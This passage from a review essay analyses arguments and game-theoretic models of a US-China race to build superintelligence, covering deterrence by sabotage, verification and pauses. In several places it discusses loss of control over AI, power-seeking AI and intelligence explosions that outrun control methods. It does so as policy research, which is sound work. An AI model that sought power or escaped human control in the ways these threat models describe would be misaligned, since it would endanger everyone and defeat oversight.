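The first premise depends on the speed of military progress. Aschenbrenner expects billions of AI researchers to compress a century of it into less than a decade. He suggests that better sensors could find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such methods.

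Aschenbrenner points out that China had built roughly as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, so it might build the larger data centres. It could also steal algorithms, because American laboratories guarded them badly. The third premise is that AI would make a dictator less dependent on other people. An army and police force of obedient machines would never mutiny, which would remove one of the main ways that dictatorships have ended.

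Aschenbrenner's case against treaties depends on how much a country could gain by cheating. In the 1980s the superpowers could safely agree to cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, and a few hundred secret ones would have changed little. A ban on all nuclear weapons would be fragile, since the first country to break it would have a monopoly. He thinks limits on AI would be fragile in the same way if a lead of months were decisive.

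The fifth premise is that a longer lead would give the United States more time for safety. With a lead of two years, it could pause for six months during an "intelligence explosion", when AI systems are rapidly improving their successors, or move much of its computing power to safety research. With a lead of two months, it could do neither. Once an American victory was certain, Washington would offer to share the peaceful benefits of the technology and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in return for China accepting safety rules and limits on the technology's spread.

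Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to wait while the United States pulls ahead. China would have the most reason to attack when it learned that it was going to lose, which is when Aschenbrenner would have the United States make its offer. He means the offer partly to prevent a last-ditch attack, but the United States could soon break its promise of non-interference without punishment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war especially plausible when the leading country cannot make such a promise credible.

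For a lead to improve safety, the leader must also choose to use it for that purpose. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would share its makers' aims. Under Biden, Buchanan wanted to use the time gained by the chip controls mainly to apply AI to military and intelligence work.

Speeding up AI development to gain a lead can itself reduce safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. They add that much safety research consists of tests that show a developer when to stop, and these tests are of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop.

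Aschenbrenner could reply that a lead allows a country to stop without immediately falling behind. That is true, but it matters how the country got ahead. Better laboratory security and restrictions on a rival's chips lengthen a lead without rushing developers at home, though they may provoke the rival. His argument therefore supports these measures more strongly than it does a crash programme.

Even a lead that is used well would address only some of the dangers. Technical research might keep an AI system obedient, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that its owners could still misuse it, a frightened rival could start a war, and companies could hand over decisions to AI until people no longer governed themselves. Societies deal with such problems through laws, negotiations and public debate, which a faster AI project doesn't necessarily speed up.

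### What else follows from the case for racing

Katzke and Futerman assume the two premises of the case for racing, that superintelligence would be decisive and that informed states put their own survival first. They argue from these premises that a race risks war, loss of control and the end of democracy at home, and that rivals who understand this are in a stag hunt.

The argument about war is an objection to the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wants. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of attack. China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to. The United States might hide its progress, but a large project uses conspicuous amounts of electricity and chips, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Finally, China might decide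 not to risk a war because it believed it had a good chance of winning the race. The race would then be close, and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

Espionage creates a similar problem. The American lead disappears if China can steal the models, but preventing the theft gives China more reason to attack the data centres.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that a decisive advantage makes loss of control more likely as well as more harmful. Dominance probably requires a sudden jump in AI ability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or intervene before anyone became dominant. After such a jump, methods that controlled earlier systems might fail, and researchers would have very little time to find new ones.

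Katzke and Futerman's argument shows that a race would be dangerous, but not that the danger outweighs the prize. They take no position on how likely loss of control is. A government might accept everything they say and still race because it thinks defeat is just as bad and more likely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control by the same reasoning. When there were fears that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view, that it was better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity.

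Katzke and Futerman's best answer is that a state deciding whether to race against a restrained rival should compare racing with mutual restraint, not with defeat. If the rival also holds back, there is no defeat to avoid, and even a moderate danger is a good reason not to race. This answer relies on their premise that states mainly want to survive, because such states gain little from dominating a rival that does not threaten them. A government that wants supremacy for its own sake gains much more, and "global dominance" in AI has been official American policy since January 2025. However, advocates of racing usually present it as self-defence, and the argument works well against them.

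### Would restraint last?

A stag hunt can still end in a race if the rivals distrust each other. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back even if it sees only a one in nine chance that its rival will too. They conclude that verification can be far from perfect and still be enough. But the required confidence is this low only because they assumed that mutual restraint is worth five times as much as racing alone.

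They agree with Vaynman and Volpe that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work. But they consider superintelligence a special case, because a project to build it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and no country's economy depends on superintelligence yet. To protect military secrets, they suggest keeping the largest training runs away from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit the training sites without seeing the military systems.

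This may be less of a special case than this suggests, because companies train commercial models in the same kind of data centre, and an effective limit would have to cover the most capable general-purpose models. Katzke and Futerman accept that an agreement should target such models. That agreement would restrict products that people already use or soon will, which gives companies and governments reasons to resist it.

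Katzke and Futerman concede that an agreement would become harder to verify if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that algorithmic progress will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement that relied on monitoring large data centres might therefore work for some years and then fail.

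Inspectors also have to discover cheating early enough for the other side to respond. If a three-month lead is decisive, discovering a secret project after six months is too late. A larger advantage from being first can therefore make a race more dangerous and an agreement harder to verify. Katzke and Futerman would answer that a cheater faces the same risks of war and loss of control as any other racer, so it has little reason to cheat. This argument works only if the cheater also believes the risks are large.

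They think fear of conflict may be enough to enforce an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum disagree, arguing that enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to respond to quite small violations. They find few concrete proposals apart from severe economic sanctions.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In a joint paper, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a harsher kind of enforcement, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang is a technology entrepreneur.

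1. A state that alone had superintelligence could destroy its rivals, and no promise would reassure them.
2. Rivals can disrupt large AI projects.
3. They will do so if they think a project is about to give its owner dominance.
4. A state that expects sabotage will not make an open bid for dominance.

Rivals could therefore restrain each other without trust, and might later turn this standoff into a formal agreement with inspections.

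In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the second premise by arguing that frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and produce too much heat to bury easily. They add that most laboratories have poor security and that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. An attacker could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and use missiles only as a last resort.

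The nuclear comparison is somewhat misleading because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. A saboteur does not need a secure second strike, and the threat may work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

Iskander Rehman and his co-authors doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined state, because protecting a project takes money and time that would otherwise go into research. They add that a state reveals its intentions if it hides its data centres and refuses to negotiate. They still expect the threat to deter most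 states, but here they defend a weaker claim, that sabotage would slow a bid for dominance.

#### Detection and red lines

Deterrence also requires a state to notice its rival's progress in time. The main red line for Hendrycks and colleagues is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and development fully autonomously. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks this process might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections it takes months or years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if necessary.

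They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody has defined "sufficiently", yet no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. However, everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas AI's share of research inside a company can rise gradually and out of sight. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents may already have brought the early stages of an intelligence explosion, so a rival would have to work out from a distance when humans had stopped making important contributions.

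A mistake could do great harm. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state that wrongly concludes its rival is training a powerful model at a hidden site and fires missiles at it. Destroying a data centre also would not destroy the algorithms already discovered. They expect better algorithms and chips to eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, so sabotage could delay progress but not stop it permanently. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is a temporary measure, meant to gain some years to build something more stable.

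#### Escalation

Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. If superintelligence threatens a state's survival, they argue, its leaders will consider sabotage with or without a doctrine, and clear warnings should make mistakes less likely. This is a fair reply to the general complaint that sabotage is dangerous, but a weaker one to the worry that better defences would leave missiles as the only effective threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that even leading cyber powers have rarely done severe, targeted damage to an adversary. They can't say whether deterrence or an unrestrained race carries more nuclear risk.

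Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They think either might take the risk if the rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, as Kennedy risked war over Cuba. But MAIM depends on rivals believing the threat of attack long before that point.

The Lowy Institute article on AI deterrence objects that the advantage of being first destroys deterrence. Nuclear rivals reach a stalemate because the second to get the bomb can still retaliate, but the second to reach AGI may never catch up. Each side therefore has reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other does. The article calls this the "suicide region", in which both governments know that the technology is unsafe but each fears the other's victory more.

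David Tan develops the idea mathematically in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In his model, states may deploy AGI even when they expect to lose by it, as long as they expect to lose more by coming second. If going first is worth −10 and coming second −50, a state that expects its rival to deploy will try to deploy first. Tan concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they do not change the payoffs.

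But in this example, both states get 0 if neither deploys, which is better than going first. A pause would therefore have to change only what the states expect of each other. Tan's conclusion is more persuasive for a pause that nobody can verify.

The Lowy argument also assumes that the state in second place can respond only by speeding up. If that state can disrupt the leader's project, being ahead is worth less, because the project may never be finished. MAIM is meant to work before the leader gains a first-mover advantage. The Lowy objection still holds if the second-place state notices the leader's progress too late or its sabotage fails, and both are plausible.

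### Whether winning brings dominance

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the premise that all these arguments share. They picture AI development as a series of numbered capability levels. Advocates of racing seem to assume that some level brings dominance over everyone below it. But a state at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Dominance would then depend on the size of the gap, and a state could reach AGI first without getting far enough ahead.

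They give several reasons why a large gap may be hard to open. Developers may get diminishing returns from more data and computing power, while a follower can learn from the leader's models. States can also steal a model outright. Experts generally rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-point scale, where five means protection against the best-resourced states. Rivals can also use sabotage. Even a state with a large lead in AI would have to turn it into a lead in weapons, which takes factories and, for now, depends on robotics, where progress is slow.

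The obvious counterargument is that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve one another, might turn a lead of weeks into an enormous gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress also increases the chance that people lose control of AI, and a state that lost control of its AI would not dominate others. This reply will not persuade a government that is confident of staying in control, because it lowers the expected value of winning only by raising the expected loss that all sides would share.

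Model theft also has mixed effects. If rivals can always copy the leader's model, nobody gains a lasting advantage, so winning is worth less. But the leader loses the extra time that Aschenbrenner wants to spend on safety, and a less careful state gets the same model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider none of their reasons conclusive and suggest only that they modestly reduce the value of winning.

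Their case against racing therefore relies more on a state's ability to influence its rival. They do not say whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They think no government is ever in that position, because its restraint, offers and threats affect the rival's choice.

### Three risks of a race

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, divide the dangers of a race into defeat, war and loss of control. They argue that even the danger of defeat can be a reason not to race, because a state may provoke a contest that would not otherwise have happened and then lose it. Since they see little evidence that China was racing for superintelligence, they think the United States has more to lose than to gain by starting one.

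They argue that war could break out even without a deliberate attack on data centres. Governments can count a rival's missiles but cannot reliably measure its AI, so two states may each think they would win a war. A state might also enter a crisis without knowing that an enemy had already broken into its computer systems. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that AI could encourage riskier nuclear postures and leave leaders less time to respond, even if both sides could still retaliate. The danger of war could therefore grow even if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive.

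Rendall and colleagues think preventive war is less likely than Katzke and Futerman do. Leaders who have never seen superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and so see nothing worth attacking. The same disbelief would make them careless about losing control of AI. Conflict over Taiwan is a more familiar danger. The island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and an AI race would add to the tension over its status.

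On loss of control, Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The survey measures opinion, and AI might seek power without gaining it. They also describe a "unilateralist's curse". If several developers judge separately whether a system is safe, the least cautious one decides for everyone, however careful the others are.

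Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people can't yet imagine. Rendall and colleagues answer that something can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They are right, but the comparison does not help a government judge whether the probability is 1% or 50%.

Their most practical proposal is to share methods for keeping AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No state benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so even enemies have reason to share these methods, and neither side has to verify a promise. But an AI system that obeys its owner more reliably is also a more useful weapon. In Stafford and colleagues' earlier model, a modest improvement in safety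 can also tempt rivals to deploy a dangerous technology sooner.

### The case for going faster

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, disagrees that speed is the main danger. In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which no state knows how close its rivals are to building it or what they intend, because this uncertainty leads to miscalculation. Faster and more open progress would shorten this period and give states similar expectations. She adds that AGI might then help states predict better and misunderstand each other less, because it would be "cognitive infrastructure" as well as a weapon.

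The missile gap supports part of her case, because uncertainty contributed to the American build-up. But satellites ended that uncertainty, which faster missile production would not have done. Her remedy needs openness as well as speed, but competition gives developers and governments reasons for secrecy. Brundage, in the same collection, argues that speed itself is the problem because rivalry already leads companies to cut corners. The editors suggest that the dispute depends partly on whether competitive pressure makes openness less likely.

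Even if openness survived, it might not calm rivals. Kreps's argument is most convincing if AGI brings large but bearable advantages, because states could then see that they had less to fear than they thought. If AGI is decisive, the laggard could instead learn from clear information that it is about to lose. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, openness was likewise dangerous in highly decisive races between close rivals.

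### Where the arguments divide

These authors disagree about the size of the prize, the likelihood of the shared loss and whether states can check each other's promises.

| Source | Prize | Shared loss | Checking promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Decisive | Serious, but a leader with time can reduce it | Too unreliable until one side is sure to win |
| Katzke and Futerman | Decisive, for the sake of argument | Large enough to make restraint better | Good enough for a stag hunt |
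| Hendrycks and colleagues | Decisive | Greatest when AI research becomes autonomous | Needs the threat of sabotage |
| Lowy Institute | Decisive | High, but states race anyway | Trust is not enough |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Possibly not decisive | High, from several separate causes | Needs strong enforcement |
| Rendall and colleagues | Uncertain | Too serious to ignore | Uncertain, and harder over time |
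| Kreps | More than a military advantage | Mostly from miscalculation | Openness can reduce mistakes |

If leading in AI brought a smaller advantage, almost every proposal here would be easier to carry out, because states would have less reason to race, attack a rival's data centres or cheat on an agreement. Doubts about decisive advantage are therefore useful even to people convinced that AI is dangerous, though they affect a government's behaviour only if that government shares them.

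The disagreement about the shared loss is harder to state precisely because the authors combine different dangers. The chance of losing control depends largely on the technology and how carefully people develop it, whereas the chance of a preventive war depends on what rivals believe and could be high even if superintelligence proved impossible to build. The lead Aschenbrenner advocates might reduce the risk of losing control while increasing the risk of preventive war.

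Aschenbrenner differs most from Katzke and Futerman on verification. If inspectors could reliably find a secret project within weeks, his main objection to a treaty would be much weaker. But a state that preferred mutual restraint might still feel compelled to race if inspectors could find the project only after a cheater had gained a decisive lead. Hendrycks and colleagues would let states act without an agreement, but their scheme requires much the same information, because a state would have to find a project before sabotaging it.

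## Models of 2025 and 2026 that separate the prize from the shared loss

The arguments over decisive advantage depend on the sizes of the prize and the shared loss, but few include an estimate of either. The 2013 race model could represent higher stakes only as a larger prize. From 2025, several researchers published models with separate values for the prize and the shared loss, so that one can rise while the other stays the same.

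A model's result depends heavily on whether it includes the shared loss. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, each country values its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, with no term for a disaster. Since safety work slows a country down, both countries cut it to the minimum. The paper's justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while loss of control lies in the future. But a country that cares only about its relative position has no reason to fear a loss that falls equally on both sides. The dilemma therefore follows from the formula and is not evidence about real governments.

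### When racing is the better choice

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country gets A and the other gets B, so the prize is A − B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. Both countries suffer a shared loss, c, if either accelerates.

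Suppose first that the rival is cautious. Accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average. The country also loses c by accelerating, so accelerating is the better choice if the gain exceeds c.

If the rival accelerates, the country can again raise its chance of winning by 0.5 − x if it accelerates too. This time it incurs c whatever it does, so accelerating is always the better reply.

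The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) exceeds c. When c is larger, it is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call by the broader term "coordination game". The table shows one country's average payoff when A is 100, B is 0 and x is 0.3, so accelerating against a cautious rival gains 20.

| Choices | Shared cost 10 | Shared cost 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 50 | 50 |
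| This country accelerates alone | 60 | 40 |
| Both accelerate | 40 | 20 |
| This country is cautious alone | 20 | 0 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

In the right-hand column, a country should be cautious if it sees at least a two-thirds chance that its rival will be too. That threshold is the gain of 20 divided by the loss of 30. The simpler game with prizes of 4 and 10 is a special case of this one, in which a country that races alone always wins.

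As in that simpler game, doubling both the prize and the shared loss changes nothing, because the gain from accelerating also doubles. The trust needed in the stag hunt stays at two thirds.

Mutual acceleration also remains stable however large the shared loss is, because both countries suffer the full loss if even one accelerates. Abraham and colleagues note that the game would change if a second racer made a catastrophe more likely. In the example, a country would do better to hold back even against a racing rival if joining the race added more than 20 to the loss.

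### How higher stakes amplify an existing tendency

AI earns money and military advantages long before AGI arrives. A second version of the model therefore runs in rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries collect interim returns. Each gets C if both are cautious, and a country that accelerates alone gets F. If each country keeps to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual caution is stable when

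((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

The left side is a country's eventual gain from accelerating against a cautious rival, spread over the rounds before AGI. The right side is the extra income that caution brings in each round.

Suppose p is 0.9, so nine rounds pass without AGI on average. With the prize of 100 and a shared loss of 10, accelerating is worth 10 in the end. If caution earns 2 more per round, perhaps because customers will pay for reliable products, it earns 18 over the nine rounds, and both countries can hold back. When the prize and the shared loss double, accelerating is worth 20, more than the 18 from caution, and restraint breaks down.

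With a shared cost of 30, the same doubling has the opposite effect. Accelerating loses a country 10 in the end, but suppose faster releases also bring in 2 more in revenue per round, or 18 in total. This outweighs the loss of 10, so the countries race for short-term income even though AGI itself gives them no reason to. Doubling the stakes raises the final loss to 20, which is more than the extra revenue, so mutual caution becomes stable.

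| Shared cost | C − F | Left side at first | Left side with both stakes doubled | Effect of doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1.11 | 2.22 | Caution stops being stable |
| 30 | −2 | −1.11 | −2.22 | Caution becomes stable |

Raising the prize and the shared loss together amplifies whatever tendency the contest for AGI already has, because interim returns matter less by comparison. Higher stakes weaken the commercial reasons for caution if the prize dominates, or for haste if the shared loss does. If interim returns rose in the same proportion, the higher stakes would have no effect.

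A belief that AGI is close has the same effect. If p falls to 0.8, only four rounds pass without AGI on average, and a difference of 2 per round adds up to 8 instead of 18. The countries with the shared loss of 10 then start to race, while those with the shared loss of 30 can stop, so news of a breakthrough could intensify some rivalries and calm others.

#### Restraint under threat

Countries can also respond to what their rivals do. Abraham and colleagues examine the grim trigger strategy, in which both countries stay cautious until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. This can keep both countries cautious even when a one-time choice would be a prisoner's dilemma.

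Suppose again that the shared loss is 10 and that caution and speed bring the same interim returns. If a country breaks the agreement, there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives in that round, while the country still has an advantage, and its average payoff is then 60. Otherwise it faces an open race worth 40. Breaking the agreement is therefore worth 42 on average, compared with 50 for keeping it. If the chance of AGI arriving in a round were 60%, breaking the agreement would be worth 52, and the threat of an open race would no longer deter the country.

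A round in this calculation is the time a rival needs to notice a breach and respond. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each month, the threat works when rivals notice within a month but fails when they need seven months, because AGI will more likely than not arrive first. Verification therefore has to get faster as AGI gets closer.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result for two firms that see each other's models only after a fixed delay, when the models go on sale. If the danger is high enough, the firms can keep to a safe pace however long the delay is. At intermediate levels of danger, they can do so only if the delay is short enough, because a longer delay lets a cheater build a bigger lead in secret. If the danger is low, they can't keep to a safe pace even when the delay is very short.

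### Four outcomes when states can pause

In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a pausing state that wins has none. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 minus the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when the advantage is 1. A catastrophe harms both states, and the harm can be many times the value of victory.

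These numbers and the size of one state's lead determine which of four cases applies. In one, both states race. In another, both pause. In a third, only the laggard races. In the fourth, called Trust, the states either both pause or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

If two equally capable states both pause in a winner-take-all race where luck plays a small part, each expects a payoff of 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses wins about 82% of the time, and 15% of those victories end in catastrophe. Its expected payoff is about 0.695 minus 0.123 times the loss from a catastrophe. Racing alone is therefore worse than a mutual pause when that loss exceeds 1.59 times the value of victory.

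Pausing while the rival races is much less attractive. It reduces a state's chance of winning from 50% to 18%, but it reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 12%, because the reckless rival will probably win. A state should pause alone only if a catastrophe is more than 8.86 times as bad as victory is good. When that ratio is between 1.59 and 8.86, each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause.

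The paper's formulas give these ranges for the loss from a catastrophe. In the last column, the front-runner has a lead of 0.2, and so an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| Outcome | Equal states, winner takes everything | Equal states, winner's advantage 0.7 | One state ahead, winner takes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 1.59 | Below 0.81 | Below 1.35 |
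| Trust: both pause or both race | 1.59 to 8.86 | 0.81 to 5.91 | Never |
| The laggard races alone | Never | Never | 1.35 to 3.56 |
| Both pause | Above 8.86 | Above 5.91 | Above 3.56 |

A smaller prize makes a pause easier in every respect. A lead has mixed effects. The front-runner can pause while the laggard races and still win 62% of the time, which supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead improves safety. But racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, so a mutual pause becomes possible only when a catastrophe costs more than 3.56, compared with 1.59 for equal states. Above 3.56, it is the only stable outcome, whereas equal states might still race out of mistrust until the cost reached 8.86. At intermediate costs, the front-runner will pause whatever its rival intends, so it needs a way to make racing less attractive to the laggard rather than reassurance about the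 laggard's intentions.

The thresholds also depend on how far luck can overturn a lead. Roussel and colleagues describe the variable that measures this as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their formula one of the two states always wins. The variable is the inverse of what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness. Doubling it from 0.1, the value in the table, to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds for equal states from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.76 and 2.16, because cutting corners no longer improves a state's chances as much.

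The paper argues that states are moving towards the conditions for a pause because the perceived cost of losing control is rising. It cites opinion polls, government actions and a March 2023 open letter, with more than 30,000 signatories, that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. But the paper's model measures the cost of a catastrophe relative to the value of victory. Over the same years, governments also came to see a larger prize in AI, and the United States made global dominance its policy. If the perceived cost and the prize have grown at the same rate, the prospects for a pause have not improved. The paper says that its conclusion holds only if the other variables stay stable, but its evidence doesn't establish that they do.

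### An agreement not to build

In both of these models, someone still wins when everyone is careful. In Abraham and colleagues' model, cautious countries keep developing AGI, but more slowly, and in Roussel and colleagues' model, states that pause can still reach superintelligence first. An agreement not to build such systems at all is different because no one would win.

Suppose a mutual halt is worth 0 to each state. A state that builds alone gains 1 if its AI remains under control and loses 9 if it doesn't, which is the doom outcome. At a 10% chance of doom, the 90% chance of gaining 1 offsets the 10% chance of losing 9. Above 10%, a state that trusts its rival to halt has no reason to build. In general, a mutual halt is stable once the chance of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss from doom. For a government that considered doom 99 times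 as bad as winning is good, the threshold would be 1%.

The loser's payoff doesn't appear in this formula, because a state that builds while its rival has stopped runs no risk of coming second. Fear of Chinese domination therefore gives the United States no reason to break a halt that China is keeping, but it does raise how confident the United States must be that China is keeping it. Suppose the chance of doom is 20%. If losing to the rival has a payoff of −1, a state should keep to the halt when it sees at least a 44% chance that the rival is doing the same. If the payoff is −5, it needs 71% confidence, and if losing is as bad as doom, it needs 80%.

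In the RAND model, by contrast, the loser's payoff affects the temptation to cheat, because a cautious country still has an even chance of losing and can reduce that chance by accelerating. If losing becomes worse, so that A − B rises from 2 to 6, the gain from accelerating against a cautious rival triples, and so does the shared loss needed to deter acceleration.

Fear of defeat thus undermines an agreement to go slowly by making each state more tempted to cheat and more suspicious that its rival is cheating. It undermines an agreement to stop only by increasing suspicion. This is an argument for a halt over a slower race when both governments dread coming second. But a halt would also deprive states of the benefits of superintelligence, and the calculation assumes that nobody else builds it in the meantime.

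### Sabotage and races already under way

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, first models the United States and China as each making a single decision. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the stable outcome is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated dealings between the two countries, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems. Cooperation would then rest on an interest in preventing that spread.

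This sequence resembles the result from Abraham and colleagues: the prize alone leads to conflict, and a large enough shared loss makes it possible to avoid. But the two papers disagree about repeated dealings. In Abraham and colleagues' paper, they can sustain restraint because a country that cheats loses its rival's future cooperation, while in Root's they intensify the rivalry. Whether repeated contact between Washington and Beijing encourages restraint therefore depends on what each can gain or destroy between meetings.

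David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the most pessimistic result, that a larger shared loss does not slow a race. In Tan's model, a state compares deploying AGI first with letting its rival deploy first. The expected loss from a disaster is the same in both cases, so only the prize and the cost of development affect the decision.

The shared loss also cancels out in Abraham and colleagues' model when the rival accelerates, because a country then suffers it whatever it does. Tan notes that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan's model assumes the rival is accelerating. The two results are compatible, since a shared loss can restrain a state only if it thinks its rival might hold back.

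Shrinking the prize also works in Tan's model, but the loser's share has to be large. If the expected loss from a disaster is ten times the cost of development, the loser must receive about 48% of the winnings for the rivals to wait as long as is best for them jointly. Tan also expects verification to help while it shows that the rival is far from AGI, but to cause panic near the end, when the side that is behind learns that it is about to lose and launches whatever it has.

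### Two countries that each act as one

All the models of states so far treat a country as a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices. But companies also compete with one another, and each has less reason than its government to consider the harm a disaster would cause.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses an illustrative model of three laboratories to measure the effect of that competition. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A laboratory that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three have at stake.

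In Gan's main scenario, racing laboratories complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff would extend it to 69 months and cut that chance to about 4%. The 18-month and 75% figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates of the actual danger.

Gan then separates two reasons for racing. Laboratories contest the prize, and each counts only its own share of the harm from a catastrophe, which is a third of the total in this case. If Gan removes the contest first, the difference in risk between racing and the common rule shrinks by more than 90% when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and by 69% when it is 25%. The contest accounts for less of the difference if Gan first removes the neglect of others' losses. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts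 for 65% of the difference in the more dangerous scenario and 44% in the less dangerous one.

These percentages depend partly on how Gan set up the calculation. Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the effect of speed on the contest so that the model produces that result. Gan therefore attributes to the prize whatever the other motives can't explain. The direction of the finding is more reliable than its size. It supports treating the prize and the shared loss separately, because even a laboratory that counted all the harm would have a reason to hurry as long as it could win something by arriving first.

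Each laboratory races harder when there are more of them, and one laboratory slowing down achieves much less than a common rule because its rivals only partly follow. Two governments might therefore be in a stag hunt while their companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each government would then have to restrain its own industry before it could offer the other anything. Roussel and colleagues point out that a governing party in the United States also has to think about the next election, which may reward policies that are bad for the country in the longer term.

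#### Unequal rivals

The models also tend to give both countries the same prize. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the United States may be more interested in building the most advanced AI models, and China in spreading their use. Suppose the shared loss is 10 and the prize is 100 for the United States but only 40 for China. China gains 8 by accelerating against a cautious rival, which is less than the loss, so it would stay cautious if the United States did. The United States gains 20 and accelerates whatever China does. China then does better to accelerate too, so a race begins even though only the United States had a reason to start one.

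Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not appear bent on racing, which suggests that this has not happened so far. One possible reason, besides a shortage of chips, is that Chinese leaders expect to lose little by coming second, since a follower can copy what the front-runner has built. If second place is as good as first, the prize in the model is zero and a country has no reason to accelerate, even against a rival that is racing. Abraham and colleagues list this possibility among the things they left out, and it may be the most important omission for China.

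### Agreement about the danger

In the basic versions of these models, both sides also see the same danger. If they don't, a large shared loss can become a reason to race. Tan calls this the saviour premium. A state that thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's expects disaster to be less likely if it wins the race, and the larger the disaster would be, the more that reduction in risk is worth.

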